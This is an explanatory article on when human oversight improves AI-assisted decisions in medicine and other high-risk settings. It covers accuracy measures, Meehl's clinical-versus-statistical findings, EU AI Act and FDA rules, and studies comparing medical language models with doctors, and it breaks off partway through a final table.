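# Human oversight of AI in health care and other high-risk settings: when a system is accurate enough to improve human decisions

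## Diagnostic decisions and how their accuracy is measured

Human oversight of AI means any arrangement in which a person can detect, correct or stop a system's errors. Hospitals, courts and welfare agencies that use AI in their decisions have to decide whether a person, such as a clinician or a judge, will review every output, a selected few or none. More checking is sometimes safer, but people make mistakes too, and a reviewer who overrules a system may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Whether review helps therefore depends partly on how accurate the reviewer and the system are. Much of the evidence on this comes from medicine, where researchers can often find out later who was ill.

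A setting is high-risk when a wrong decision can do a person serious harm that is hard to reverse. A missed tumour keeps growing, a needless operation can't be undone, and a defendant acquitted after three months in jail can't get that time back. The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the concern as harm to safety, health or fundamental rights, and names a system's intended purpose as a decisive factor in its classification. Medical regulators also consider how much weight the output carries. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* reproduces an international grid with categories from I to IV. Software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition falls into category IV. Software that only informs a clinician about the same condition falls into category II, as does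 software that diagnoses a non-serious one.

Three kinds of system appear often in the research. Image readers take a scan, an X-ray or a photograph and return a score for how suspicious it looks, often marking the suspicious spot. Risk scores combine a short list of recorded facts, such as age, blood pressure or previous arrests, to estimate how likely an event is, such as a heart attack within ten years or a missed court date. Language models can work through a patient's record, including free-text notes, and answer in prose, perhaps with a ranked list of possible diagnoses or advice on what to do next. Prose is harder to mark right or wrong than a number because someone has to decide, for instance, whether a list with the correct diagnosis in third place counts as correct.

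With any of these systems, there are three ways to decide a case. In the unassisted decision, a person decides without seeing the system's output. With the system alone, the output is the final decision. In the assisted decision, a person sees the output and then decides. At a bail hearing, these would be a judge with only the case file, a score with a fixed threshold for release, and a judge with both the file and the score. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi base a formal analysis on the same three decisions. They mark each one right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns for a case. Some are desirable, such as a person correcting the system's error. In one perverse pattern, the person and the system were both right on their own, but the assisted decision was wrong.

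### Ten thousand people and one reader

Suppose 10,000 people attend a screening programme and 100 of them have the disease, a prevalence of 1%. A reader, either a radiologist or an image-reading system, calls each scan positive or negative. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the reader calls positive. If it is 80%, the reader detects 80 of the 100 ill people and misses 20. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the reader calls negative. If it is 92%, the reader correctly calls 9,108 of the 9,900 healthy people negative and wrongly calls 792 positive.

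| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called positive | 80 | 792 | 872 |
| Called negative | 20 | 9,108 | 9,128 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The reader finds 80 of the ill people, misses 20, and raises 792 false alarms. For someone who receives a positive result, the chance that it is correct is 80 out of 872, or about 9%. This is called the positive predictive value. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, is 99.8%, which is only slightly higher than the 99% chance that a person picked at random from the 10,000 is healthy.

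Even a careful reader can have a predictive value of only 9%. When healthy people outnumber ill ones by 99 to one, an 8% error rate among the healthy produces far more false positives than there are true cases. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to developing evidence for new tests, gives the example of a test that is 90% sensitive and 80% specific. If half the people tested have the condition, 82% of positive results are true, but if 5% have it, only 19% are. Sensitivity and specificity don't change with prevalence in this way, provided that the reference standards are the same and the settings and patients are similar. Those conditions may not hold when a hospital buys a system that was tested somewhere else.

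Plain accuracy, the share of all people classified correctly, is a bad summary measure. The reader classifies 80 ill people and 9,108 healthy ones correctly, for an accuracy of 91.9%. Calling everyone healthy without looking at a scan would be 99% accurate but would miss every ill person. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* (2025), a review of systems that classify recordings of children's breathing, warns that any single figure can reflect the mix of ill and healthy people in the sample as well as the quality of the test. A fair evaluation needs all four counts, but many of the studies in the review did not report enough to reconstruct them.

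Readers and systems usually start with a degree of suspicion, which someone must then turn into a yes or a no. The operating point is the cut-off at which a score counts as positive. *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?* describes a group of patients between the clearly normal and the clearly ill, for whom any cut-off is arbitrary. Lowering the cut-off misses fewer ill patients but produces more false positives, and raising it does the opposite. The figures below are invented, except those for the original reader, but they show a typical pattern.

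| Operating point | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill people found | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cut-off | 90% | 86% | 90 | 1,386 | 6.1% | 86.0% |
| Original reader | 80% | 92% | 80 | 792 | 9.2% | 91.9% |
| Higher cut-off | 70% | 96% | 70 | 396 | 15.0% | 95.7% |
| Everyone called healthy | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | none | 99.0% |

The lower cut-off finds ten more ill people but also produces 594 more false alarms. Measures of accuracy can't determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because it depends on the disease and on what the follow-up test involves. Plain accuracy rises with each row down the table, even though fewer ill people are found. Researchers often plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and report the area under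 it, where 1 is perfect. The area is useful for comparing systems, but a clinic has to choose one cut-off, which is a single point on the curve.

All these counts depend on knowing who was ill, which is decided by a reference standard such as a biopsy or the patient's state after two years of follow-up. Many clinicians call this the "gold standard", but *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* notes a shift to "reference standard" because of doubts about the validity of some of these standards. Even rare errors in the standard can distort results substantially. Suppose that, among the same 10,000 people, the standard wrongly labels 1% of the healthy ones as ill. That adds 99 people to the "ill" column. The reader correctly calls most of them negative, but these calls are counted as missed cases. If the reader's errors are unrelated to the standard's, measured sensitivity drops from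 80% to about 44%, even though the reader's performance hasn't changed. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* models this downward bias and finds that it grows sharply, for both sensitivity and specificity, as the standard gets worse.

The bias can also make a system look more accurate than it is. If experts label the test images by looking at the same images as the system, they may well miss the disease it misses, and those misses are not counted. A published sensitivity of 95% may then mean only that the system agrees with the experts. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of AI that looks for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots, cites a label with a sensitivity of 0.27 against histopathology (the examination of tissue under a microscope), which means the label missed nearly three quarters of the disease. Reporting guidelines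 in this field require researchers to describe their reference standard, but according to the review, none requires them to say whether they established it independently of the test.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The dispute over whether a person or a formula should make the final decision predates computers. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board on predicting which prisoners would offend again after release. He scored 21 facts about each man as 0 or 1 and added up the scores. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 factors in their favour committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

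Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered studies of this sort in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Many people at the time doubted that statistics about groups could be applied to an individual. The psychologist Gordon Allport had argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. He either will or won't, for reasons in his own life. Bradford Hill, an epidemiologist and early advocate of the randomised trial, rejected this objection because, if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be useless too.

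Meehl set rules for comparing the predictions of clinicians and statistical formulas. The question must have a short list of possible answers, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. The clinician and the formula use the same information, which the formula combines by fixed steps and the clinician combines in his head. Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria are. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, according to a passage by Meehl that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

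In some of the comparisons, the clinicians had more information than the formula used. In one, a clerk predicted the first-quarter grades of 162 Minnesota students by putting their high-school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. The counsellors had both numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student, but the quality of their predictions was not significantly different. Melton ran an early test of assisted decisions. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students, and their average error was significantly larger than the formula's. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction before making their own, they still tended to do worse than the formula alone, though this result was of borderline significance. However, the weaker predictors among them improved when they had the formula's table, and predicted as well as the stronger ones.

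Meehl was cautious about how much this proved, partly because he knew little about the clinicians' skill. Some researchers had also tested their equations on the same people they had used to fit them, which makes an equation look more accurate than it is. And nearly all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis. Later reviews found the same pattern across a wider range of predictions. Recht summarises a 2000 review of 136 comparisons by William Grove and colleagues. The formula was clearly better in 46% of them, the two were within about five percentage points of each other in 48%, and the clinician was clearly better in fewer than 6%. A 2006 review of 48 comparisons by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues favoured the formula in 52% and the clinician in 10%. Both reviews compared unassisted clinicians with the formula alone, so their percentages don't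 show what happens when the clinician sees the formula's answer.

Recht thinks the result is close to inevitable once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success. Sort people into groups whose recorded data are identical. Nothing in the data separates the members of a group, so they all get the same prediction, *p*. Let *q* be the share of the group to whom the event in fact happens. If each prediction costs its squared distance from the outcome, counting the event as 1 and its absence as 0, the group's average cost is

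*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and this is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The best possible prediction is the group's own rate, which is what an actuarial table tries to estimate from past cases. A clinician with the same data can match that rate but not improve on it. The table itself has the advantage only while the future resembles the past, and Recht stresses how often it doesn't. Populations change, and medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades although they lose their value within years.

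The argument also assumes that the person and the system have the same data, which is not so in Meehl's best-known example. An actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table doesn't account for the injury, while anyone who has seen his cast will put the chance near zero. Cases like this are a main reason to hope that a person could improve on a system that is more accurate overall. Campagner and colleagues include them in their framework as cases where the human judgement is right and the system's is wrong.

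Meehl accepted that "broken leg" cases occur, in which a clinician knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, but he would not take the clinician's word for which cases these were. A clinician who calls a case an exception is making a prediction, and researchers can count how often such predictions are right. In yes-or-no decisions, each correct override gains one right answer and each mistaken override loses one. If a clinician overrules the formula in 40 cases and is right in 15, the result is 10 fewer right answers than the formula alone would have given, even if all 15 were real broken-leg cases.

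The number of such cases depends on what information the system can take in. In Meehl's day, someone first had to reduce a patient to scores and coded entries. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed electronic health records. A fracture that a nurse has typed into the notes is therefore available to the system, though the system may not use it well. The clinician's advantage is then in knowing what nobody has written down, such as how the patient looked when walking in.

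## What counts as human oversight

A radiologist who approves AI-drafted reports and an auditor who checks a sample of last month's reports both provide human oversight, but they can't catch the same errors. The radiologist works in another building and never meets the patient. A clinician who watched the patient walk in can use what she noticed only if she takes part in the decision. The auditor's check comes too late for anyone whose treatment has already gone wrong.

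### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What the person sees | When | Errors the person can still catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The case and the system's output | Before deciding | Any error that the evidence in the case reveals |
| Approval | A finished output, usually with the case behind it | Before the output takes effect | The same, if the person looks past the output at the case |
| Flagged cases | The cases that a rule picks out | Before the decision on those cases | Errors among the flagged cases |
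| Monitoring | Running totals and alarms | While the system works through many cases | Faults large enough to shift the totals |
| Audit | A sample of finished cases | Days or months later | Recurring errors, in time for later cases |

If an AI system reads the screening tests of the same 10,000 people, 100 of whom are ill, it calls 872 people positive, including 792 who are healthy, and 9,128 negative, including 20 who are ill.

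When the system gives advice, a radiologist looks at each scan, sees the system's score and writes the result herself. She may see the score before or after forming her own view. If she records her view first, the hospital can later compare her unassisted decision with the system's.

With approval, the system writes the result and she signs or changes it. She could in principle catch every error, but to find the 20 patients the system missed, she would have to reread 9,128 scans it called negative, and 99.8% of those results are correct. In practice, approval differs from advice when she is tired or busy, because she can issue a result with a click instead of having to produce it herself.

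If the hospital sends her only the positive scans, her workload falls to 872 scans, and she can dismiss false alarms before anyone orders a biopsy. But nobody reviews the scans of the 20 patients the system missed. The hospital could instead send her the scans on which the system is least certain. Choosing a rule for which cases to send to a person is known as the problem of deferral. Under any such rule, the system alone decides the remaining cases.

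Someone who monitors the system watches a dashboard and can switch the system off. If a new scanner made the system call 15% of people positive instead of 8.7%, she would probably notice within days. But if the system began to miss 30 ill people instead of 20, the number of positives would drop from 872 to 862, which nobody would find unusual.

An audit can find missed patients, but slowly. A random 5% sample of the negative scans has 456 scans and includes, on average, one of the 20 missed patients. The hospital can call that patient back, but it needs a much larger sample, or several years of small ones, to learn whether misses are becoming more common or cluster in one group of patients.

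People often call advice and approval "human in the loop" and monitoring "human on the loop", though they use these labels loosely. An organisation can also combine arrangements, for instance by having clinicians handle flagged cases while an auditor checks a sample of the rest.

### Effective and nominal oversight

Oversight in any of these arrangements can be nominal, meaning that a person is present but errors get through as they would have without her. An effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome and evidence beyond the system's output. A judge who sees only a risk score of 8 out of 10 can't tell that a clerk entered the wrong date of birth. The overseer also needs enough time to examine that evidence and the competence to interpret it, which includes knowing where the system tends to fail. She needs a motive to correct errors, too. If her manager questions every override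 and never questions an approval, she has a reason to approve. All of these conditions are necessary, so an expert with full authority but only ten seconds per case still can't provide effective oversight.

In an invented example, a radiologist has six hours a day to approve 300 AI-drafted reports on chest X-rays, or 72 seconds for each. Reading an X-ray properly and comparing it with the draft takes three minutes, so she can do this for only 120 of them. If 3% of the drafts, or nine a day, contain a serious error and she picks her 120 at random, she will on average fully check three or four of the nine. She will catch the others only if the draft itself looks odd, for example because it mentions a pregnancy in an elderly man.

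She can edit any draft, is trained to read the image and has it on her screen, but she lacks time. She also has little motive to check the drafts, because 291 of the 300 are right, approving one takes a second, and each correction puts her further behind. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

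The hospital can truthfully state that a radiologist approved every report, although for 180 of them she did little more than click. It could hire more radiologists or send her fewer reports. It could also have her read 120 properly, leave the other 180 to the system alone and audit a sample of those. This last option would take about as much of her time as she spends now, plus the audit, but the hospital would know which reports nobody had checked.

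### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, such as a hospital or a welfare office, which uses it. The Act's text on oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is mainly about the provider's product.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. An audit months later would not satisfy this requirement on its own.

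Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both from the intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph puts particular weight on risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and data quality. A provider therefore can't offer human review as a substitute for an accurate system.

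Under paragraph 3, the measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
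- (b) remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Clause (d) suits a clinician who decides or approves individual cases, and clause (e) suits someone who monitors many. The Act doesn't specify which of the five arrangements a hospital should use, and it doesn't generally require a person to check every output. The list covers information and competence in clauses (a) and (c) and power in clauses (d) and (e), but it doesn't mention time.

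Paragraph 5 does require a check of each case for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. If a camera system matches a passer-by to a watchlist, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The benefit of a second check depends on whether both people make the same mistakes. For example, if each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4% of false matches. If the same blurred photographs fool both of them, the figure could be as high as 20%, in which case the second check adds nothing. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

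*Article 26*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use a system according to the provider's instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A radiologist with 72 seconds per report could argue that she lacks this support, but the article does not specify how much time is enough. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) also lists duties on data quality and monitoring, and says that when a risk appears, deployers must inform those concerned and suspend use. Employers must tell workers before they introduce a high-risk system at work. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, deployers must also inform people when they use such systems to make decisions about them.

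None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

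In December 2025 the European Commission proposed taking most AI-based medical devices out of the Act's scope. The EU's medical device regulation does not require human oversight, so it was unclear whether these devices would still need it. The agreement that the European Parliament and the Council reached on 7 May 2026 did not include the proposal. Writing before the Omnibus was formally adopted, Hogan Lovells therefore expected in *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* that the Act and the device regulation would both continue to apply. The Commission could make exemptions only through implementing acts, in limited circumstances where a sector's rules already contain similar requirements. The 2028 date for medical devices is consistent with that expectation.

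Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find little in the Act's legislative history to explain why it names automation bias. Their main objection is that the duty to address this bias falls only on providers. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, but an overseer's reliance on the system also depends on her workload, fatigue, training and accountability, which are largely in the deployer's hands. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should place the duty on deployers too, because an overseer can hardly be competent if she doesn't know about a bias that the legislature thought important enough to name.

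They also worry that the word "aware" could let a provider add a warning to the manual and claim to have complied, while our radiologist would still have 72 seconds per report. Because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, they read clause (b) as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely. No court has to accept this interpretation. They acknowledge that it could also lead a provider that fears liability for over-reliance to design a system that casts so much doubt on its own output that people reject correct answers.

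The General Data Protection Regulation, another EU law, is stricter about nominal oversight. Its Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score counts as an automated decision if it in effect decides the loan, even if someone at the bank has the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

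### The FDA's test for decision-support software

In the United States, the FDA considers whether clinicians can check a recommendation when deciding whether the software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies this exclusion. The guidance is non-binding and dated 29 January, and it replaced a version from earlier that month.

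Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace. It must work with the kind of medical information that clinicians use in a patient's care, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software for decisions about a patient.

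For this last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, how they built and validated it, and what is missing or unusual in the case at hand. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure. The clinician can see which practice guidelines the list comes from, how the patient's data match their criteria, and whether any expected data were missing from the record. The FDA also expects her to have the time and training to understand those guidelines.

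Unlike Article 14, the FDA's guidance explicitly takes time into account. The FDA does not think software for critical, urgent decisions can meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It cites automation bias, which it says increases under time pressure and can lead people to follow bad advice or fail to act because no alert appeared. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but the same software remains under FDA oversight if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency previously placed its limit on software for urgent decisions under the third criterion, and that it still hasn't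 said when a decision counts as time-critical.

An image reader fails the first criterion however easily a radiologist can check it, so the software that drafts our radiologist's reports is a device. Whether a clinician can check the software matters more for risk scores and for language models that work from written records. In the EU, human review is an extra duty for systems that the law already treats as high-risk, whereas in the US the opportunity for review is one of the conditions for exempting software from device regulation. The American approach therefore depends heavily on clinicians doing the review. The developer describes the intended use, but the hospital decides how many recommendations a clinician handles in an hour, and they may arrive too fast for her to check, even if the software allows it in theory.

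### Green's critique and the case for testing

Green thinks that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful", which usually means that officials can override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too heavily. These policies all assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green's first objection is that, on the available evidence, people mostly can't.

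His second objection, which follows from that, is that officials who believe a person will catch the mistakes may approve an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected as too inaccurate or unfair. The rule makes the system look acceptable without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who signed off on the decision, even though she had little chance of spotting the error.

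The argument can hold even if oversight catches some errors. Suppose a welfare agency's system makes 100 harmful errors a year beyond those its staff would have made without it, and reviewers catch 40, leaving 60. If the promise of review persuades a second agency to adopt the same system with the same results, the total is 120, which is worse than one agency using it without review. This reasoning applies only if the second agency would otherwise have refused the system, which a survey of policies can't establish. If it would have bought the system anyway, it is better off with reviewers who catch 40% of the errors than with none.

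One reply to Green is that researchers can measure whether people can correct a particular system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. In a checklist audit, an auditor checks whether the overseer has had training and a warning about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but our radiologist's hospital could tick every box. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

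Such a test could use 1,000 stored cases, with the system's output wrong in 50 of them. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30 of the 50, or 60%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so even a test of this size gives only a rough estimate. The researchers also have to count the errors she introduces. If she wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs, she introduces 19 errors, fewer than the 30 she corrects. But if the system is wrong in only 1% of cases in daily use, the same rates mean that for every 1,000 outputs she corrects six errors and introduces about 20. Test results can also mislead because reviewers may work more carefully when they know someone is watching, and the hospital may give them fewer cases than on a normal day.

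Langer and colleagues acknowledge that tests need specialists in experimental methods, that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat tests after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and moving to a test when the checklist results are unclear. That would save money, but the radiologist's case suggests that a clear pass on the checklist can be wrong.

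Some oversight decisions have no agreed right answer to test against. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that the selection rate for minority groups will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, a ratio of 75%. This is unfair by the provider's measure, but an overseer might reasonably disagree because one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. In medicine, a reference standard can often show whether a decision was right, so tests of oversight are easier to score there than in hiring or welfare.

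It is hard to prove afterward that automation bias caused a particular mistake, because a single wrong approval could have many causes. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on experts who examine the conditions in which the overseer worked. Time stamps would help. For example, a log of 300 approvals, most made within a few seconds of opening the report, would be strong evidence that the overseer wasn't reading the X-rays.

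Green also wants evidence, but before anyone uses the system. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show from empirical research that its planned oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. Article 14 specifies no such test. Laux and Ruschemeier regard testing each oversight scheme for automation bias as a possible gold standard, but they doubt that EU legislators or standards bodies will want to impose the expense on every high-risk system.

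## Comparing a system's accuracy with human performance

A hospital choosing between these arrangements needs to know whether its clinicians or the system would make fewer errors. In four recent studies, language models performed as well as doctors or better. How far these results apply in a clinic depends on the cases, doctors and scoring methods the researchers chose.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley et al., 2026) reports six experiments that tested OpenAI's o1 models. In the most realistic one, o1 and two attending (fully qualified) physicians read the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department and listed up to five possible diagnoses for each. They did this using the record as it stood at triage, after the emergency physician's assessment, and at admission to hospital.

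MIRA, an AI agent from Jakob Kather's team in Dresden, works inside a simulated hospital record system. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), it questioned virtual patients, ordered tests and planned treatment in more than 500 real emergency cases. Physicians used the same tools.

Google's AMIE holds consultations by text chat. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), actors played 100 patients, each of whom had three visits with AMIE and three with a primary care physician. Specialists rated the resulting treatment plans without knowing which ones were AMIE's.

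Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, prompts one language model to play five doctors who debate what to ask or test next. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Another model held the case file and released each finding only on request.

The scores for MIRA below come from the Financial Times report *AI medical tools match or surpass doctors for advice*.

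| System | Cases | Doctors | Result, system v doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 76 emergency patients | 2 attending physicians | Exact or very close diagnosis at triage: 67.1% v 55.3% and 50.0% |
| MIRA | 311 of its 574 stored emergency cases, eight conditions | 6 physicians | Correct diagnosis: 87.1% v 78.1% |
| AMIE | 100 acted scenarios | 21 primary care physicians | Appropriate plan at first visit: 88% v 74% |
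| MAI-DxO | 304 published cases, of which doctors saw 56 | 21 generalists | Correct diagnosis: up to 85.5% v 19.9% |

### Cases and information

When a system and doctors are tested on different cases, their scores may differ only because one set was easier. Nori and colleagues scored their system on all 304 cases and the doctors on the 56 most recent. This mismatch did not give the system an advantage, since AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set.

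Information is harder to equalise. Researchers can give the system and the clinicians identical material to test who makes better use of it, or give each what they would have in the clinic to test who would decide better there. Brodeur and colleagues gave both the same text. The two physicians never saw or heard the patients, so they could not observe things clinicians ordinarily notice, such as how distressed someone is. The system's 12-point lead over the better physician at triage therefore applies only to working from written records.

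Adam Rodman, a co-author of the study, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The records were real and unstructured, which makes this experiment stronger than one with written vignettes. But they contained only what a nurse or doctor had already chosen to ask about and write down.

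MIRA had to get its information by questioning virtual patients, which were unusually good at answering. A referee of Kather and colleagues' *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) objected that the software playing the patient acted as a "perfect historian" because it drew on discharge summaries, which doctors write after they have worked out what happened. The team responded with 933 audits of the simulated patient and with adversarial tests. The referee was satisfied, but noted that only a prospective trial could remove the limitation completely.

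### The reference standard

When a hospital scores a system against its own radiologists' past diagnoses, the radiologists are right by definition and every disagreement counts as the system's error. If the people who set the labels saw the system's output first, the comparison is biased in the system's favor. A fair comparison needs a standard that neither the radiologists nor the system produced, such as a biopsy result. In bail cases, the decision makes the outcome data incomplete, because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have returned to court if released.

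Someone also has to mark a language model's answers. Brodeur and colleagues had two further physicians score the lists of diagnoses without knowing who wrote them. The blinding worked, since one marker answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. However, the two markers gave the same score only 54% of the time, which adds noise to every percentage in the experiment. Microsoft used o3 as its judge, and its best system also ran on o3. In-house physicians re-marked 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with o3 on five, finding it too strict in four of them. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 65 points.

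MIRA's standard was the discharge diagnosis in a public hospital dataset, which neither MIRA nor the comparison physicians had produced. That is reasonable for appendicitis, but less so for treatment, where the hospital's choice may not have been the only good one. The scoring method can also matter a lot. In the first draft, MIRA matched 94.6% of the drugs patients had been taking before admission, and the physicians matched 5.1%. The physicians could write "continue home meds", which is normal shorthand, but the phrase counted as no match. After the team gave credit for it, a group of board-certified physicians departed from the record in only 11.5% of decisions.

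Treatment plans seldom have a single right answer, so Palepu and colleagues had specialists rate them, partly on agreement with British guidelines. At the first visit, AMIE kept its treatments within the guidelines more often than the physicians did, 89% to 75%. Both could consult the same 627 guidelines, but AMIE's lead may partly reflect that the physicians practised in Canada and India, and that AMIE can process a couple of hundred pages in about a minute.

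### The human comparator

A claim that a system is "better than doctors" means little until one knows which doctors. On Microsoft's cases the average doctor got 19.9% right and the best got 41%. A group can do better than any of its members. The reader in the earlier screening example had 80% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If three such readers vote and their errors are unrelated, the majority detects an ill person with probability

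0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or 89.6%, and the same calculation gives a specificity of 98.2%. A system that beats one reader may therefore lose to a small panel. Real panels gain less than this, because readers tend to miss the same faint tumours.

Human performance also depends on the resources people can use. Nori and colleagues told their doctors not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the solutions to the cases were online. The doctors also had no colleagues or textbooks to consult. All 21 were generalists, who might refer patients like these to a specialist, and the journal had picked the cases for their difficulty. Their 20% accuracy is a fair estimate for a generalist working alone from memory, but a patient with an illness this hard to diagnose would normally see several doctors who look things up. Nori and colleagues ask whether the system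 should be compared with one physician or a hospital team.

Palepu and colleagues measured how much reference material improved the accuracy of primary care physicians and AMIE, an AI system, on multiple-choice questions about medicines. The physicians answered first from memory and then with the drug's label in front of them. On the easier questions, their accuracy rose from about 47% to 67%, while AMIE's rose from 53% to 74% when it could search drug formularies. Comparing AMIE with references to physicians without them would therefore show a gap of 27 points. When both had references, the gap was six points and not statistically significant, although AMIE kept a significant lead of ten points on the harder questions.

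The first draft of the MIRA paper compared the system with four residents and two specialists, none certified in emergency medicine. After referees objected, the team added four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience, and MIRA still did better, which answers much of the objection. The o1 experiment had only two physicians, both internists. Their scores differed by 5 to 9 points, so a different pair could have noticeably changed the gap between the physicians and o1.

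### Prevalence and operating points

Test sets often have a far higher proportion of sick patients than a clinic does, because a set with a realistic rate of a rare disease would have to be enormous to include enough cases. Microsoft's cases include no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. If a system also diagnosed a rare disease in every healthy person who came in tired, its score on this test would not fall. Kather and colleagues left out patients with ambiguous diagnoses and at first used only patients whom the hospital had admitted. They later added 80 cases to test whether MIRA could identify patients who should go home.

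The mix of patients matters most when the system and the person strike different balances between sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a human reader has 80% sensitivity and 92% specificity, and both judge the same 10,000 people.

| | 1% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 100 | 2,000 |
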